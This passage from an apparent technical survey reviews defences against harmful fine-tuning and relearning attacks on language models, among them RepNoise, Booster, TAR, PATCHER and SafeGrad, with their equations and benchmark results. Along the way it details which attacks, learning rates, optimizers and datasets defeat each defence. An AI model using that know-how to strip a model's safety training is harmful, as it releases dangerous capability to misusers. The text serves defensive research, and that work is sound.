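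Fine-tuning changes activations by changing weights, so other defenses prepare for weight changes directly. Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA) adds the idea that some refusals need more preparation than others. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on Alpaca with 10% harmful data mixed in, while repeatedly checking its answers to the prompts from its safety training. They called an example vulnerable if the model's answer turned from safe to harmful at any check, and invulnerable otherwise.

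Mostly the same examples were vulnerable when the customer's task or the share of harmful data changed. A defender can therefore identify them in advance with a trial attack, without knowing what a real attacker will use. The model's loss on these examples also rose faster when its weights changed.

For each group $i$, let $\ell_i$ be the average loss on the group's safe answers. VAA's objective for the group is

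$$f_i(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_i(\theta+\epsilon_i),\qquad \epsilon_i=\alpha\,\frac{\nabla\ell_i(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\ell_i(\theta)\rVert}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the weight change the defender prepares for. During training, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, so the model first learns to refuse and then learns to refuse even when its weights are changed.

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all examples, which can hide a high loss in a small group. If 900 examples have a loss of 0.1 and 100 have a loss of 1, the average is 0.19. VAA instead minimizes the worse group's objective. It draws each batch from one group, and a high loss makes that group more likely to be drawn again.

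The tests used full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Averaged over four tasks, a seven-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers 24.8% of the time with VAA, 31.3% with Vaccine and 34.5% with ordinary safety training. On the sentiment task, VAA lowered the rate from 32.9% to 20.0%. Without the two groups, VAA lowered it only to 26.4%, so about half of the improvement came from treating vulnerable examples separately. The groups found with a Llama model also worked for Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate after five passes over the data was 22.1% with VAA and 33.1% without it.

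Chen, Han and colleagues don't claim that VAA fully prevents the loss of safety. On the sentiment task, the rate of harmful answers rose from 14.6% after one pass to 20.0% after five, and doubling the share of harmful data raised it to 25.3%. In longer attacks by Zloczower and colleagues, VAA kept harmfulness low throughout for only one of four models.

The same kind of worst-case training can protect unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. A relearning attack fine-tunes the model on a few examples of what it was supposed to forget. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, defend against this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an older technique that looks for parameters whose neighbors have a low loss too. Their objective is

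$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)\Big].$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model no longer produces the unwanted knowledge, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when it still does well on everything else. As in VAA, the estimated worst change points along the gradient. For a small $\rho$, substituting it gives

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert.$$

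The defender lowers both the forget loss and its slope, which favors a flat region where a short relearning attack should have little effect.

A defender can't make this region arbitrarily large. Fan and colleagues used $\rho=0.01$. They found that $\rho=0.001$ gave little protection and $\rho=0.1$ interfered with the unlearning.

They tested the method on Zephyr-7B-beta with the biosecurity questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice exam used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. After unlearning, the model answered 26% correctly with or without SAM, which is about chance level. Relearning from 20 examples raised accuracy to 43% without SAM but only 30% with it. After 60 examples, accuracy was 63% without SAM and 55% with it, so SAM still helped, but most of the forgotten knowledge had come back. SAM slightly reduced general knowledge, with MMLU accuracy at 42% instead of 44%.

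Low-Rank Extrapolation (LoX) aims for a flat region without any training. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, take a model's weights before and after safety training and extend the difference between them. For each weight matrix, the released weights are

$$W_{\text{LoX}}=W_{\text{base}}+\Delta W+\alpha\,P_k\,\Delta W,$$

where $W_{\text{base}}$ is the matrix before safety training and $\Delta W$ is the change that safety training made. A singular value decomposition splits $\Delta W$ into separate directions, ordered by size, and $P_k$ keeps only the largest $k$.

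The method uses the smallest number of directions, $k$, that makes the base model about as safe as the safety-trained one. For the main model, $k$ was 6 and $\alpha$ was 1.25, so the change along those six directions became 2.25 times as large and the rest stayed the same. Extending the whole change broke the model sooner, and even with a few directions, too large an $\alpha$ led to meaningless answers.

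Perin and colleagues explain the effect with maps of how often the model complies with harmful requests at different points in weight space. The ordinary model sits in a narrow valley, close to the boundary of the unsafe region. LoX moves it to a flat area further away, where they expect it to stay safe "upon limited perturbation". The maps cover only two directions, chosen partly from the fine-tuning runs, so the boundary could be closer in other directions. LoX also has no $\rho$ to specify how large a change the model should withstand.

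The researchers mainly tested LoX on a Llama-2-7B model that they had safety-trained on 65,600 examples. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model complied with 63% of harmful requests without LoX and 9% with it. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, the figures were 52% and 7%. LoX did less well against identity shifting, an attack that uses ten examples to teach the model to be completely obedient. LoX lowered compliance after that attack from 84.3% to 42.3%.

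These gains depended on the original safety training. When the model had been safety-trained on only 22,500 examples, LoX made identity shifting more effective, raising compliance from 69.3% to 81.3%. Perhaps the largest directions in a weaker safety update correspond less closely to what keeps the model safe.

Perin and colleagues also tried higher learning rates and more passes over the data. On Dolly, they compared the most helpful model from each set of runs and found 33% compliance with LoX and 60% without. But when they fine-tuned on mathematics problems at their highest learning rate, LoX gave no advantage, and after the second pass it did worse. The larger steps may have carried the model out of the flat area, but Perin and colleagues did not measure this.

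### Making harmful answers harder to relearn: RepNoise

Rather than preparing the model for changes of a limited size, Representation Noising (RepNoise) tries to remove useful information about harmful material from the activations, so that an attacker has little to build on. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Representation Noising* that ordinary safety training leaves the model's internal handling of harmful material intact and only bypasses it, which would explain why attackers recover it so quickly. RepNoise is intended for open-weight models.

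The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RepNoise}}=\ell_{\text{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

- $\ell_{\text{stability}}$ is the ordinary loss on safe answers, including refusals. It keeps the model working while the other terms change it.
- $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ measures how different the activations on harmful answers are from random Gaussian noise. Lowering it makes them look more like noise.
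- $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$ is harmful loss, which training raises, as in SEAM.

The program compares activations with noise using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that it can estimate from samples of each. It applies the noise and ascent terms at every layer, since changing only the last few would leave the earlier ones available to the attacker. It skips the tokens that a harmful example shares with its safe counterpart, mainly the question, and, like SEAM, takes the logarithm of the ascent term. The paper swaps $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between its formula and its pseudocode, so anyone rebuilding the method could easily assign the published weights of 1 and 0.001 to the wrong terms.

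The theoretical case for the noise term uses mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $X$ be a harmful input, $Z$ the model's activations and $Y$ its output. Since the output depends on the input only through the activations,

$$I(X;Y)\le I(X;Z).$$

If the activations $Z$ were pure noise, they would contain no information about the input, so the output couldn't depend on it. But this applies only to the weights at release. An attacker changes the weights that produce $Z$, and the inequality doesn't prevent the new activations from containing information about the input again.

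Rosati, Wehner and colleagues add a theorem intended to show that removing this information also makes harmful weights harder to reach through training. The theorem relies on a simplified formula for the probability of getting from one set of weights to another. The formula leaves out the randomness of training and a term they acknowledge could matter a great deal, so experiments are needed to determine whether the information stays removed.

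The main experiment attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails at three learning rates. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. After the six attacks, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model between 0.08 and 0.13. With 10,000 examples at the highest learning rate, the scores were 0.73 without a defense, 0.73 with Vaccine and 0.12 with RepNoise. The attack data was entirely harmful, whereas Vaccine was designed for customers whose data is mostly harmless.

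RepNoise was the only method in the comparison that resisted all six attacks, a striking result for 2024. It lowered MMLU accuracy only from 46% to 45%, and the defended model learned five harmless tasks just as well as the undefended model.

RepNoise had been trained on the same examples that the attacker used, which is the best case for a defender. When Rosati, Wehner and colleagues used separate halves of the data for the defense and the attack, RepNoise still scored 0.10, compared with 0.74 for the undefended model. It also remained effective when the attacker used categories of harm absent from the defense's training data. However, all these examples came from BeaverTails, so they were similar in style.

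Other experiments tested whether RepNoise works as intended. A simple classifier was less accurate at telling harmful from harmless text when it used the activations of a RepNoise model, and attacking the model did not restore its accuracy. Keeping the first ten layers fixed during defense training removed the protection completely, while fixing only the output layer made almost no difference. This supports the idea that the defense has to change layers far from the output.

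The RepNoise paper reports some successful attacks. Raising the learning rate to $3\times10^{-4}$ with 10,000 examples brought harmfulness to 0.74, and the outcome of some attacks depended on the random seed. Later comparisons under fine-tuning-service conditions were also less favorable to RepNoise. With 10% harmful data in the sentiment task, Liu and colleagues measured 26.6% harmful answers for RepNoise, compared with 30.9% for ordinary safety training.

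RepNoise's clearest limit was that its protection depended on the attacker's data. The RepNoise model scored 0.06 after an attack with 100 BeaverTails examples, but 0.74 after an attack with 100 examples from the benchmark in Qi and colleagues' 2023 study. When Rosati, Wehner and colleagues added other examples from that benchmark to the defense, the score fell to 0.01. RepNoise seems to have made one collection of harmful answers hard to relearn, but not harmful answers in general. A defender would therefore need examples close to whatever an attacker might choose.

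## How defenses rehearse the attack during training

Several anchoring defenses repeatedly simulate harmful fine-tuning during training, check how well the attack worked, and adjust the original model so that the next attack works less well. Peter Henderson and colleagues, who proposed self-destructing models in 2023, took this approach in a method called MLAC. They trained BERT-style models, older language models that fill in missing words instead of writing text, to keep a simulated attacker's loss as high as possible. Despite the name "self-destructing", this goal is closer to anchoring than to what SDD attempts. Later methods simulate attacks of one to several hundred steps.

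### Training on the outcome of an attack

Let $A_T(\theta)$ be the parameters after $T$ steps of harmful fine-tuning that start from $\theta$. The defender looks for parameters that minimize

$$\mathcal L_{\text{res}}(A_T(\theta))+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{keep}}(\theta).$$

The resistance loss $\mathcal L_{\text{res}}$ is low when the attacked model is still safe, and $\mathcal L_{\text{keep}}$ is low when the unattacked model works well. Researchers call the simulated attack the inner loop and the updates to $\theta$ the outer loop. The technique comes from meta-learning, which normally searches for parameters that let a model learn new tasks quickly, but here the defender wants parameters that make the model learn harmful tasks slowly.

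The outer loop needs to know how a change to the starting parameters would alter the result of the attack. If $g_T$ is the gradient of the resistance loss at the attacked parameters, and the attacker uses plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the exact gradient at the starting parameters is

$$(I-\eta H_0)(I-\eta H_1)\cdots(I-\eta H_{T-1})\,g_T,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of harmful loss at step $t$. This product is very expensive to compute, so all the defenses described below that use gradients through a simulated attack leave it out and use $g_T$ alone. In effect, they assume that moving the starting point moves the end point by the same amount.

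That assumption becomes less accurate as the attack gets longer. Suppose the curvature of the harmful loss makes every factor equal to 0.99 in some direction. Then 53% of a small adjustment by the defender survives 64 steps of the attacker's training, and less than 1% survives 500 steps. The simplified gradient is still computed as if the whole adjustment remained.

### One harmful step: Booster

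Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, rehearse a single step. They had observed that training on harmful data quickly lowers harmful loss, while training on a harmless task slightly raises it. Booster therefore penalizes the amount by which one harmful step would lower harmful loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\left[\mathcal L_h(\theta)-\mathcal L_h\!\left(\theta-\alpha\frac{g_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert}\right)\right].$$

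$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary safety-training loss, $g_h$ is the gradient of harmful loss, and $\alpha$ is the length of the simulated step. For a small $\alpha$, a first-order expansion gives

$$\mathcal L_h\!\left(\theta-\alpha\frac{g_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert}\right)\approx\mathcal L_h(\theta)-\alpha\frac{g_h\cdot g_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert}=\mathcal L_h(\theta)-\alpha\lVert g_h\rVert.$$

The expression in square brackets is therefore about $\alpha\lVert g_h\rVert$, and lowering it makes the harmful loss less steep. The simplified gradient causes little error here because the simulated step always has the same length, so the part that Booster ignores is only of order $\alpha^2$.

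Nothing in this objective raises the loss on harmful answers. The Booster model starts with a lower loss on these answers than a model with ordinary safety training, but its loss falls much more slowly during fine-tuning. After 2,000 steps, the ordinary model has the lower loss. Measuring harmful loss only at release would make Booster look like the weaker defense.

The main test used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples of a sentiment task. When 10% of the examples were harmful, the Booster model gave harmful answers 8.3% of the time, compared with 33.7% after ordinary safety training. At 20% harmful data, the rates were 25.5% and 61.7%. Booster did not reduce accuracy on the task. More data weakened its protection. With 2,500 examples, 10% of them harmful, the rate was 50.9% with Booster and 75.3% without it. Booster also helped little when the customer's task consisted of general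 instructions and training lasted 100 passes. The rate was then 36.7% with Booster and 40.7% without it.

Booster needs few harmful examples, since 50 were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers down to 5.1%. But like CTRAP, it is sensitive to the length of the simulated step, $\alpha$. Increasing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the rate from 8.3% to 72.4%, far above the 31.8% that Huang and colleagues measured with no simulated step.

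### Slope and curvature: BECON

Other researchers have tried to slow harmful training by changing the curvature of harmful loss. They aim for a large condition number, $\kappa=\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$, the ratio between the Hessian's largest and smallest singular values. A loss with a large condition number is like a long valley with steep sides. Steps short enough to be safe on the sides make slow progress along the floor. For losses that curve upward in every direction, a classical result about gradient descent states that

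$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\left(1-\frac1\kappa\right)^t\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the minimum.

When $\kappa$ is large, the right-hand side hardly falls from one step to the next. But as *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* points out, it is only an upper limit on the remaining distance, and an attacker may do much better. Take the loss $\tfrac12(1000a^2+b^2)$, which has a condition number of 1,000, and start at $a=b=1$, where the loss is 500.5. A single step with a learning rate of 1/1000 brings $a$ to 0 and $b$ to 0.999, and the loss falls to 0.5. The classical result guarantees only a 0.1% reduction in squared distance, but this step removes 99.9% of the loss because it starts on the steep side of the valley, where the gradient is large.

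BECON, the defense proposed in the same paper, therefore aims for both a large condition number and a small harmful gradient. Its theory gives a lower limit on how far the attacker still has to go. For $\kappa>2$ and learning rates in the usual range,

$$\mathcal L_h(\theta_{t+1})-\mathcal L_h^*\ge r^{t+1}\big(\mathcal L_h(\theta_0)-\mathcal L_h^*\big)-c\sum_{i=0}^{t}r^{t-i}\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_h(\theta_i)\rVert^2,$$

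where $\mathcal L_h^*$ is the lowest possible harmful loss, $r=(1-1/\kappa)^3$, and $c$ is a positive number that grows with the learning rate. (The published sum starts at $i=1$, which leaves out the gradient at the released weights. The valley example contradicts that version, and the proof supports the one given here.) A large $\kappa$ keeps $r$ close to 1, and small gradients keep the subtracted sum small.

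The theorem assumes plain gradient descent on a convex loss, which does not describe how people fine-tune language models. The sum also includes every gradient during the attacker's fine-tuning, but BECON shapes the loss only near the released weights, so later gradients could be large.

In practice, BECON uses Booster's one-step penalty, with extra weight on the harmful examples whose loss changes most, and adds two terms for curvature. Instead of computing the Hessian, the program splits each harmful batch into small groups and computes a gradient $g_k$ for each. The squared lengths of these gradients limit the singular values of an approximate Hessian:

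$$\sigma_{\max}\ge C\max_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2,\qquad\sigma_{\min}\le C\min_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2,$$

with $C$ a constant. Training lengthens the longest group gradient and shortens the shortest. Lengthening a harmful gradient works against the one-step penalty to some extent, though BECON gives the curvature terms only a fiftieth of the penalty's weight.

How much the curvature terms add depends on the task. When customers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems with 20% harmful data, the rate of harmful answers was 23.9% after ordinary safety training, 20.1% with the curvature terms alone, 10.4% with the one-step penalty alone and 3.7% with both. On a news-topic task, the curvature terms alone did as well as the full method, at 13.6%.

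The open-weight tests used purely harmful data and LoRA. This table shows the percentage of harmful answers after different numbers of passes over the data.

| Passes | TAR | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 30.0 | 24.3 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 55.1 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
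| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 59.4 | 51.9 | 52.5 |

These are single runs with no undefended control, and RepNoise's results varied widely between random seeds. Vaccine, which offered little protection in its own tests, scores almost as well as BECON after five passes, so the low scores in that row may mostly reflect a mild attack. By 100 passes, every model gives harmful answers more than half the time, so the paper describes BECON as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

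The curvature terms bring no clear gain in these comparisons. Booster scored lower than BECON at five of the six attack lengths tested, and BECON scored lower at five of six learning rates, mostly by small margins. In a separate test with full fine-tuning, BECON's rate of harmful answers stayed below 6%, but the attacker had only 100 harmful examples, and the test again had no control.

BECON looks stronger as protection for unlearning. After an attacker retrained Zephyr-7B-beta on 60 examples of the biosecurity material it was supposed to forget, the model answered 36% of the exam questions correctly with BECON and 63% without it. Fan and colleagues' flat unlearning helped much less in a similar test.

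### Sixty-four steps: TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, rehearse attacks of 64 steps. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model that already has some safeguard. To restrict dangerous knowledge, they first train the model to produce random activations on the dangerous material. To protect refusals, they start from a chat model that already refuses. Each step of the outer loop then goes as follows:

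1. The program picks a kind of attack from a prepared set and simulates 64 steps of it.
2. At intervals along the way, for example every fourth step, it computes the gradient of the resistance loss.
3. It computes the gradient of a retain loss, which protects general ability, at the unattacked parameters.
4. It goes back to the unattacked parameters and updates them using both gradients.

Measuring at several points lets one simulated attack stand in for attacks of many lengths.

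The choice of resistance loss turned out to matter a great deal. MLAC raises the attacker's own loss, so Tamirisa and colleagues tried this first. The model learned to make that loss shoot up during the first few steps of the attack, but it was low again in the later ones. For dangerous knowledge they instead chose to maximize entropy,

$$-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the attacked model gives to token $v$. Entropy is highest when the model considers every token equally likely, so that it has no idea what comes next. With this choice, the simulated attacker's loss eventually stayed high for all 64 steps. For refusals they used the DPO loss, which is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

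The retain loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x)+\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2.$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual prediction loss on ordinary text $x$, and the second part keeps the activations $h_\theta(x)$ close to their values before the outer loop began.

The researchers tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 attacks. By default, each attack lasted 500 steps, almost eight times as long as the attacks in training. They measured dangerous knowledge with the WMDP exam and general knowledge with the MMLU subjects unrelated to it. Guessing would score 25% on both. The comparison column shows the most resistant of the four other methods tested.

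| Restricted subject | WMDP, undefended | WMDP after attack, best other method | WMDP after attack, TAR | MMLU before attack, undefended | MMLU before attack, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

As of 2024, no other method had come close to TAR's level of protection, although other researchers soon disputed how durable that protection was. TAR also lowered the released model's general knowledge score by 10.6 points on average.

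TAR did much less for refusals, and it made the model considerably worse at conversation. After five attacks, the model complied with an average of 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the original chat model. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that a language model grades out of 10, dropped from 8.1 to 6.3.

Tamirisa and colleagues also mention that when TAR kept an attacker from recovering dangerous knowledge, the attacked model had usually lost its general knowledge too. In their preliminary experiments, many other defenses did not have this effect. They give no figures, but TAR seems to cause, as a side effect, some of the collapse that SDD and SEAM are designed to produce. They acknowledge that an honest user whose data happened to include some of the restricted material could end up with a poor model. Clean data caused no such problem, and fine-tuning the biosecurity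 version on economics texts raised its score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%.

### Three hundred steps: PATCHER

TAR simulates a new attack for every update of the outer loop, which takes too much compute as the attacks get longer. AntiDote, which Debdeep Sanyal and two colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids this by training a second network to produce harmful LoRA adapters directly. It alternates between improving that network and training the model to withstand its adapters.

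*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), from June, introduces PATCHER, which runs longer attacks but reuses each one many times. It simulates 300 steps of full harmful fine-tuning and records the total change to the parameters, $\delta$. For the next 1,000 updates it holds $\delta$ fixed and minimizes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathcal L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\tfrac12\,\mathcal L_{\text{align}}(\theta),$$

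so that the model learns to give safe answers both with and without the attacker's change. Then it simulates a new attack. Fifteen rounds take 4,500 attack steps, whereas a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million.

The case for longer rehearsals rests on a bound. Let $T_{\text{train}}$ be the length of the rehearsed attack and $T_{\text{test}}$ that of the real one. The relative error of the simplified gradient, compared with the exact gradient for the real attack, is at most about

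$$\eta\big[M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big].$$

$M_-$ and $M_+$ limit the curvature of the losses on harmful and safe answers, and $G$ limits the ratio between their gradients. Lengthening the rehearsal shrinks the second term but not the first, which comes from ignoring how the attack undoes the defender's adjustments. An update is guaranteed to help only if the error is below 1. For the main test attack, with 2,000 steps and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the first term alone exceeds 1 if $M_-$ is above 50. The bound also assumes plain gradient descent and a defender who has the attacker's data and learning rate. The bound gives a reason to try longer rehearsals, but experiments are needed to show that they work.

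In the main test, the attacker fully fine-tuned the model on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. Qwen3-Max, a language model from Alibaba, rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The control model had ordinary safety training. Each entry gives the percentages of harmful answers to questions from AdvBench, BeaverTails, and Qi and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, in that order.

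| Model | Source of harmful data | Control | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BeaverTails | 56.0 / 38.8 / 58.6 | 18.2 / 18.1 / 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 / 29.8 / 66.6 | 37.1 / 18.8 / 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Toxic-DPO | 76.1 / 25.2 / 71.1 | 71.4 / 15.7 / 57.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | BeaverTails | 56.2 / 39.7 / 67.2 | 33.1 / 20.4 / 31.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | BeaverTails | 90.7 / 48.3 / 91.3 | 56.4 / 26.0 / 55.5 |

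PATCHER's rehearsals used the BeaverTails dataset, and its advantage is largest when the attacker also uses that dataset. When the attacker uses Toxic-DPO instead, the rate on AdvBench questions barely changes. Vaccine, Booster and TAR mostly did no better than the control in these tests. TAR did far worse on the two Qwen models, possibly because it is designed for models that already refuse harmful requests, whereas this experiment started from models without safety training.

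The size of PATCHER's advantage depends heavily on the judge. With Qwen3-Max as the judge, the average rate of harmful answers falls from 51.1% for the control to 20.9% for PATCHER, a cut of 59%, in the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B and BeaverTails data. With four other language models as judges, the cut is between 22% and 27%. Under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, the rates are 21.6% and 16.9%. Switching from Qwen3-Max to the other judges lowers the control's rate much more than any other method's, and the paper does not explain why. PATCHER keeps its advantage under every judge, but the headline figures come from Qwen3-Max, the most favorable one.

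Simulating 50-step attacks during training gave little protection. Resistance improved quickly as the simulated attacks lengthened to 300 steps, after which the gains tapered off. Simulating a new attack every 200 updates instead of every 1,000 reduced the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench from 18.2% to 8.8%.

PATCHER does not make the attacked model less capable. When the attacker's data contained everyday instructions instead of mathematics problems, the PATCHER model scored 41.9% on MMLU after fine-tuning, compared with 35.7% for the control. An attacker who got past the refusals would therefore have a working model. Because these scores were measured after fine-tuning, they don't show how much the defense reduced the released model's capability.

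*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* also tests many changes to the attack, several of which removed most of the benefit. The rates below are averages over the three question sets, again for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Change to the attack | Control | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Everyday instructions instead of mathematics | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| A different optimizer (RMSProp) | 55.7 | 44.9 |
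| Twice the learning rate | 57.3 | 44.7 |
| Five times the learning rate | 79.9 | 64.4 |
| LoRA, at five times the learning rate | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| DPO loss, then ordinary fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.1 |
| Training against refusals, then ordinary fine-tuning | 21.3 | 28.1 |

Other changes left the defense intact. For example, putting all the harmless examples before the harmful ones gave rates of 44.5% and 30.8%.

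### Attacks outside the rehearsal

Papers on these defenses often claim that resistance to the rehearsed attacks extends to attacks not used in training. The evidence is strongest for attacks that are longer but otherwise similar. TAR rehearsed attacks of 64 steps and withstood most attacks of 500 steps, while PATCHER rehearsed attacks of 300 steps and kept a clear advantage after 2,000. In Tamirisa and colleagues' experiments, lengthening the rehearsal from 8 to 64 steps kept the attacker's loss high for longer.

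Resistance extends less reliably to attacks of a different kind. An early version of TAR failed against an attacker who trained first on ordinary text and then on biosecurity material, recovering 58.7% accuracy on the exam. After the researchers added a 64-step version of this attack to the rehearsals, the 500-step version recovered only 29.7%. Average accuracy after the other 24 attacks also fell, from about 44% to 36%, so rehearsing one attack does help against others. But once the researchers had trained against this attack, it no longer showed how well TAR would resist a new one. Even the final version was less reliable against LoRA and unusual learning rates.

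Measurements on PATCHER suggest why the kind of attack matters. During ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the loss on safe answers stays low, which is the goal of the rehearsals. When the attacker uses the DPO loss, the loss on safe answers climbs steeply after about 500 steps, and the parameters probably change in a way unlike any $\delta$ used in the rehearsals. However, PATCHER also helped against attacks that change only the prompt. It lowered the success rate of GCG, which appends an optimized string of characters to a request, from 53.5% to 15.0%.

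The TAR and PATCHER papers both suggest adding more learning rates, optimizers and losses to the rehearsals, but each addition takes computing time. Booster takes about 3.4 times as long as ordinary safety training. PATCHER takes 2.25 times as long, or 1.55 times if the attacks and the defense run in parallel on separate processors, which doubles the memory use. BECON took 5.7 hours on Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.7 for TAR, but used less memory. A developer has to do this training only once per model, but the largest model in any of these experiments had nine billion parameters.

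The loss of ability may be harder to accept, because it affects every user of the model even if nobody attacks it. BECON lowered accuracy on an elementary science exam from 76.3% to 71.7%, although the MMLU score fell by less than a point. In TAR's biosecurity experiment, quadrupling the weight on resistance lowered the attacker's average score from 39.9% to 35.2%, but also lowered the released model's general knowledge score from 62.5% to 54.7%.

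## What a provider can enforce when it runs the fine-tuning itself

A provider that runs the fine-tuning can make stronger claims than a developer who publishes a model's weights, because its customers can choose only the data. Defenses for published weights, such as BECON and PATCHER, have to withstand the learning rates, optimizers and losses chosen by whoever fine-tunes the model. The provider can also correct the model after every training step and, if it hosts the finished model, check each answer before the customer sees it.

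Filtering the data would be enough if the filter caught every harmful example. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that it can't do this, and treats the harmful and harmless examples as inseparable. The methods below deal with harmful examples left in the data when training begins.

### Correcting updates: SafeGrad and AsFT

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the part of each update that would directly undo the safety training. The provider needs a small set of harmful prompts, 100 in the paper's experiments. At every step, the program computes $g_u$, the gradient of the loss on the customer's data, and $g_s$, the gradient of a safety loss. This loss measures how far the model's token probabilities on the harmful prompts have moved from those of the original, safety-trained model.

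If $g_u\cdot g_s$ is negative, a step that helps with the customer's data makes the safety loss worse. The program then replaces $g_u$ with

$$g_u'=g_u-\frac{g_u\cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s,$$

which is at right angles to $g_s$, and updates the model with $g_u'+g_s$. Take $g_u=(2,-3)$ and $g_s=(0,1)$. Simply adding them gives $(2,-2)$, and a step against that gradient raises the safety loss. The correction turns $g_u$ into $(2,0)$, so the sum is $(2,1)$ and the safety loss falls.

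The claim is that the model can learn the customer's task without losing safety. For a plain gradient step of size $\eta$, a first-order expansion supports a version of it:

$$\mathcal L_s(\theta-\eta(g_u'+g_s))\approx\mathcal L_s(\theta)-\eta\,(g_u'\cdot g_s+\lVert g_s\rVert^2)\le\mathcal L_s(\theta)-\eta\lVert g_s\rVert^2.$$

A small enough step therefore never raises the safety loss, whatever the customer uploads, which nobody can guarantee for open weights. But the inequality covers only the provider's own safety prompts, and the experiments used AdamW, whose steps don't preserve the right angle.

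The correction itself may also do less than the name "gradient surgery" suggests. Yi, Li and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients as 0.02 for harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. At −0.16, the corrected gradient keeps almost 99% of its original length, so much of the protection probably comes from adding $g_s$ at every step.

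The main test of SafeGrad used Google's Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a sentiment task. As the share of harmful examples rose from 5% to 25%, the rate of harmful answers rose from 34.9% to 53.8% with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% with SafeGrad. Accuracy on the task averaged 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restricts updates without using any safety data. It calls the change that safety training made to the model's weights, which LoX also uses, the alignment direction. The paper claims that a model stays safe when it moves along this direction and quickly becomes unsafe when it moves at right angles to it, so that safe models occupy a "narrow safety basin". AsFT therefore penalizes the part of the fine-tuning weight change that is at right angles to the alignment direction.

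Their evidence is that harmful fine-tuning moved the weights almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006. But random directions had a cosine of only 0.008, and nearly any two directions are close to perpendicular in such a high-dimensional space. The changes that a harmless task needs are probably mostly perpendicular too, in which case the penalty works largely by limiting how far the model moves. On Llama-2-7B-Chat with a news-topic task and 20% harmful data, the penalty still reduced the rate of harmful answers to 6.0%, compared with 46.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Average accuracy across harmful-data shares from 0% to 20% was slightly higher than without the defense.

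### Choosing safety examples: SPARD

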